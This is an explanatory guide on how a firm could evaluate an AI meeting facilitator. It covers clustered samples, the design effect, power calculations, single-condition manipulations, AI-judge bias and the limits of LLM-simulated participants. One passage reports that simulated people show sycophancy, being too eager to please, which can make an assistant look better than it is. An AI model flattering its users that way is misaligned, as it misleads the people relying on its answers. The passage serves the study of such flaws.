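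Other researchers have measured interaction directly. *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction* reports that phi, a measure that can be calculated from a fairly short sample of a group's interactions, correlates with collective intelligence in groups of four. Phi is worth measuring only if it improves predictions that already account for the members' abilities. The correlation alone doesn't show that it does, because able members might both interact more and perform better.

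### Step 4: Count groups, not people

If 50 teams of four rate their meetings, the firm gets 200 ratings but less information than 200 unconnected people would provide. Members of the same team have been through the same meeting, so their answers tend to be alike. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures how alike they are:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between teams and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance among members of the same team. An ICC of 0 means that teammates are no more alike than strangers, and 1 means that they always give the same answer.

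For teams of $m$ people, this similarity multiplies the variance of an overall average by the *design effect*:

$$1+(m-1)\,\text{ICC}.$$

With teams of four and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9. The 200 ratings therefore carry about as much information as 105 independent ratings (200/1.9). If the firm ignored the design effect, its margins of error would be about 27% too small.

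Measured ICCs vary widely even within one study. *Uniform and Complementary Social Interaction* reports an experiment in which groups planned the promotion of a play. The ICC was 0.15 for people's sense of their personal value to the group and 0.47 for how strongly they identified with it. With teams of four, 200 ratings would carry as much information as about 138 independent ratings in the first case and 83 in the second.

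Adding members to each team is a poor substitute for adding teams. At an ICC of 0.3, a team can never provide more information than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent people, however many members it has. If the outcome is the team's decision, 50 teams provide only 50 observations, whatever their size. Running a simulation of the same team a hundred times gives a precise estimate of what that simulation does, but it isn't equivalent to studying a hundred teams.

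The firm therefore needs many teams to get reliable evidence about decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of teams that choose the best date, it needs about 95 teams with the assistant and 95 without, or 760 people. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take about 385 teams in each condition, or 3,080 people.

The two published trials had 70 and 46 groups per condition in the relevant comparisons. A rough 95% interval for the AI facilitator's effect in the city trial runs from 23 percentage points worse to 6 points better, and the interval for each facilitator in the hiring trial runs from 4 to 44 points better. The true effects in the two trials may therefore differ much less than the headline figures do.

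### Step 5: Change one condition and predict the result

Chance may not explain all of the difference. The city trial used GPT-4o, which sent a message every 90 seconds. The hiring trial used GPT-5, which sent a message only when it rated the message as likely to help, and could argue against an emerging consensus. The groups also differed in size, and only the hiring trial paid a bonus for a unanimous correct choice. Perhaps most importantly, every member in the city trial had facts favouring the same wrong city. In the hiring trial, each member had facts that favoured a different candidate, so one person in each group had reason to support the right answer from the start.

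Nobody can tell from two trials which of these differences mattered. Researchers could find out by changing one at a time, for example by using the newer facilitator in the city task.

The firm should do the same with its own explanation of why the assistant works, and write down its predictions before it sees the results. If the assistant helps by drawing out quiet members, it should help less in teams that collect written comments before anyone speaks, and more in teams of eight, where more people can stay quiet. If it helps just as much in every case, it must be helping in some other way.

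Changing the speaking order would test more precisely whether the engineer and the designer are waiting for others to object. If they are, asking the accountant, then the engineer, then the designer should produce three objections, and the reverse order should produce only one. The order shouldn't matter if they write their answers privately. The firm could also change the network so that members can message only the lead. The engineer and the designer should then stay silent in any order, because neither would see anyone else object.

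Such predictions can fail even when they have held elsewhere. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) found that groups assigning students to rooms kept up with the fastest individual when the task was complex, but not when it was simple. *The Task Space* finds a similar pattern for the same task. But in Whac-a-Mole, making the task harder reduced the advantage of working in a group. The firm therefore shouldn't assume that a result from one exercise applies to all its work.

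Changing a condition is also the best way to study body language. If the engineer often nods just after the accountant does, she may be responding to him, or both may be responding to the lead. Vinciarelli, Esposito and colleagues, in *Open Challenges in Modelling, Analysis and Synthesis of Human Behaviour*, describe two checks. Researchers can measure how much matching occurs by chance by shuffling the recordings, for instance comparing her nods on Monday with his on Tuesday. Shuffling doesn't rule out the lead's influence, so they can also alter what one person sees. In one videoconference experiment, a program replaced a participant with an avatar and secretly weakened its nods. The other person then nodded and turned their head more, which shows that one person's nods affect another's.

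Such tests are harder to run cleanly on simulated groups that hold conversations. In a traditional model of how a product spreads, one number sets how strongly people imitate their neighbours, and a researcher can raise it to see the effect. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, point out that conversing agents have no such number. Researchers also have to limit the length of conversations and tell the agents what to discuss to get a usable simulation, and these choices may produce the result.

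### Check the members and the decision rule too

A simulation can predict a group's outcome correctly while misrepresenting its members. In the Prisoner's Dilemma study, simulated players cooperated about as often as real ones but were far too alike. The firm should therefore also check whether simulated members differ from each other as much as real ones do, and whether they respond to each other in the same way. For example, it could measure how often the engineer objects when the accountant has already objected and when the accountant hasn't.

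Likewise, in the trial of the assistant, the firm may be worse off if assisted teams choose better on average but all make the same mistakes, because one bad suggestion could delay every product at once.

Teams may also do better simply because the assistant changes how they decide. In *When none of us perform better than all of us together*, Meslec and colleagues (2014) had 333 students rank 15 items by their importance for survival, first alone and then in groups of about four. Some groups received an analogy that encouraged them to identify the best contribution. These groups averaged 3.05 on a measure of strong synergy, meaning performance beyond that of the best member, compared with −2.47 and −1.36 in two other conditions. If the assistant moves a team from following one member's lead to comparing arguments, a page of instructions might have the same effect.

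### What can make the results misleading

Models may have read about well-known experiments, including their solutions, in training. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) therefore uses hidden-profile puzzles written for the study. It has two equally difficult sets, so that a test with AI agents can be compared fairly to a test with people. New puzzles matter less if the assistant never learns the facts, as in the hiring trial, where it didn't know how any candidate was rated.

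Using an AI judge can also distort the results. In the city trial, GPT-4o was both the facilitator and the judge of which facts people had mentioned. If its summaries led people to use wording that it recognises more easily, the number of facts it counted could rise even though people shared nothing new. In the hiring trial, people classified all 3,655 messages, and two of them independently coded 22% of the transcripts to check that they agreed. Madden warns that AI judges can favour answers because of their position or length, or because they resemble the judge's own. A firm that uses an AI judge should swap the order of the answers and check a sample by hand.

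Simulated users can make an assistant look better than it is. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists sycophancy, or being too eager to please, among five problems with simulated people. If a simulated engineer politely answers every question from the assistant, the firm learns little about a real engineer who finds the assistant annoying. The paper also lists homogenisation, which means that simulated people vary less than real ones. In a game where players request between 11 and 20 points and get a bonus for asking for one less than their opponent, models almost always chose 19 or 20. People's choices varied much more, with a median of 17.

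The choice of human participants also matters. Everyone in the city trial lived in the United States, and both trials brought strangers together for one text chat. The engineer, by contrast, has to work with her lead the next day, which may make her slower to object. Simulating the missing participants isn't a reliable substitute, because Anthis and colleagues report that models over-represent the opinions of wealthy, young and liberal people in Western countries. A firm with offices in Osaka and Chicago should test teams in both.

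Discarding incomplete groups can also hide harm. Córdova and colleagues dropped 48 of their 186 groups under rules they had set in advance, mostly because somebody didn't cast a final vote. If an assistant irritated people so much that they left, a trial that counted only complete groups would miss this. The firm should report how many groups it loses in each condition, as Alsobay and colleagues did. They lost seven groups in each of three conditions and 15 in the condition with a human facilitator, where each group had an extra member who could drop out.

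Published guidance on simulated people addresses some of these problems. Madden recommends specifying the human comparison in advance, generating each simulated answer independently, accounting for how reliable people's own answers are, and reporting the accuracy and spread of answers for each subgroup. This advice mainly concerns individuals answering questions. For groups, the firm could measure reliability by giving some teams a second, equally difficult exercise and checking how consistently they perform.

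### Trials with people and what simulation can save

Trials with strangers can be cheap. Córdova and colleagues paid $2.80 per person and a bonus of $1.50 to each member of a successful group. The total for the 138 groups was about $1,460, not counting platform fees or payments to people in discarded groups. Paying the 1,475 participants in the city trial $3.75 each cost about $5,500. Trials with real teams cost more. If an hour of each employee's time costs $60, the firm's trial with 760 people would cost $45,600, and the one with 3,080 people nearly $185,000.

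A simulation can reduce this cost by screening out bad versions of the assistant before any employee uses them. It can quickly reveal that a version leaks private messages, talks too often or overlooks a silent member. These faults are visible in the assistant's own behaviour, so the simulated people don't have to be very realistic. Anthis and colleagues likewise consider simulations ready for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives.

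Recorded human discussions are often a better source for such checks. Alsobay and colleagues have released 14,343 messages from their trial, along with everything their facilitator received and wrote. The firm could stop a recorded discussion where one member had gone quiet and see what each version of its assistant would say. It couldn't learn from the recording how people would have replied, or therefore whether the decision would have improved.

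Suppose the firm has 20 versions, four of which would help its teams. If a simulation passes three of those four and four of the other 16, the firm has to test only seven versions on people, but it loses one good version. It won't know these pass rates in advance, so it should also test a few randomly chosen rejected versions on people. If the rejected versions help teams as much as the ones that passed, the simulation isn't a useful filter.
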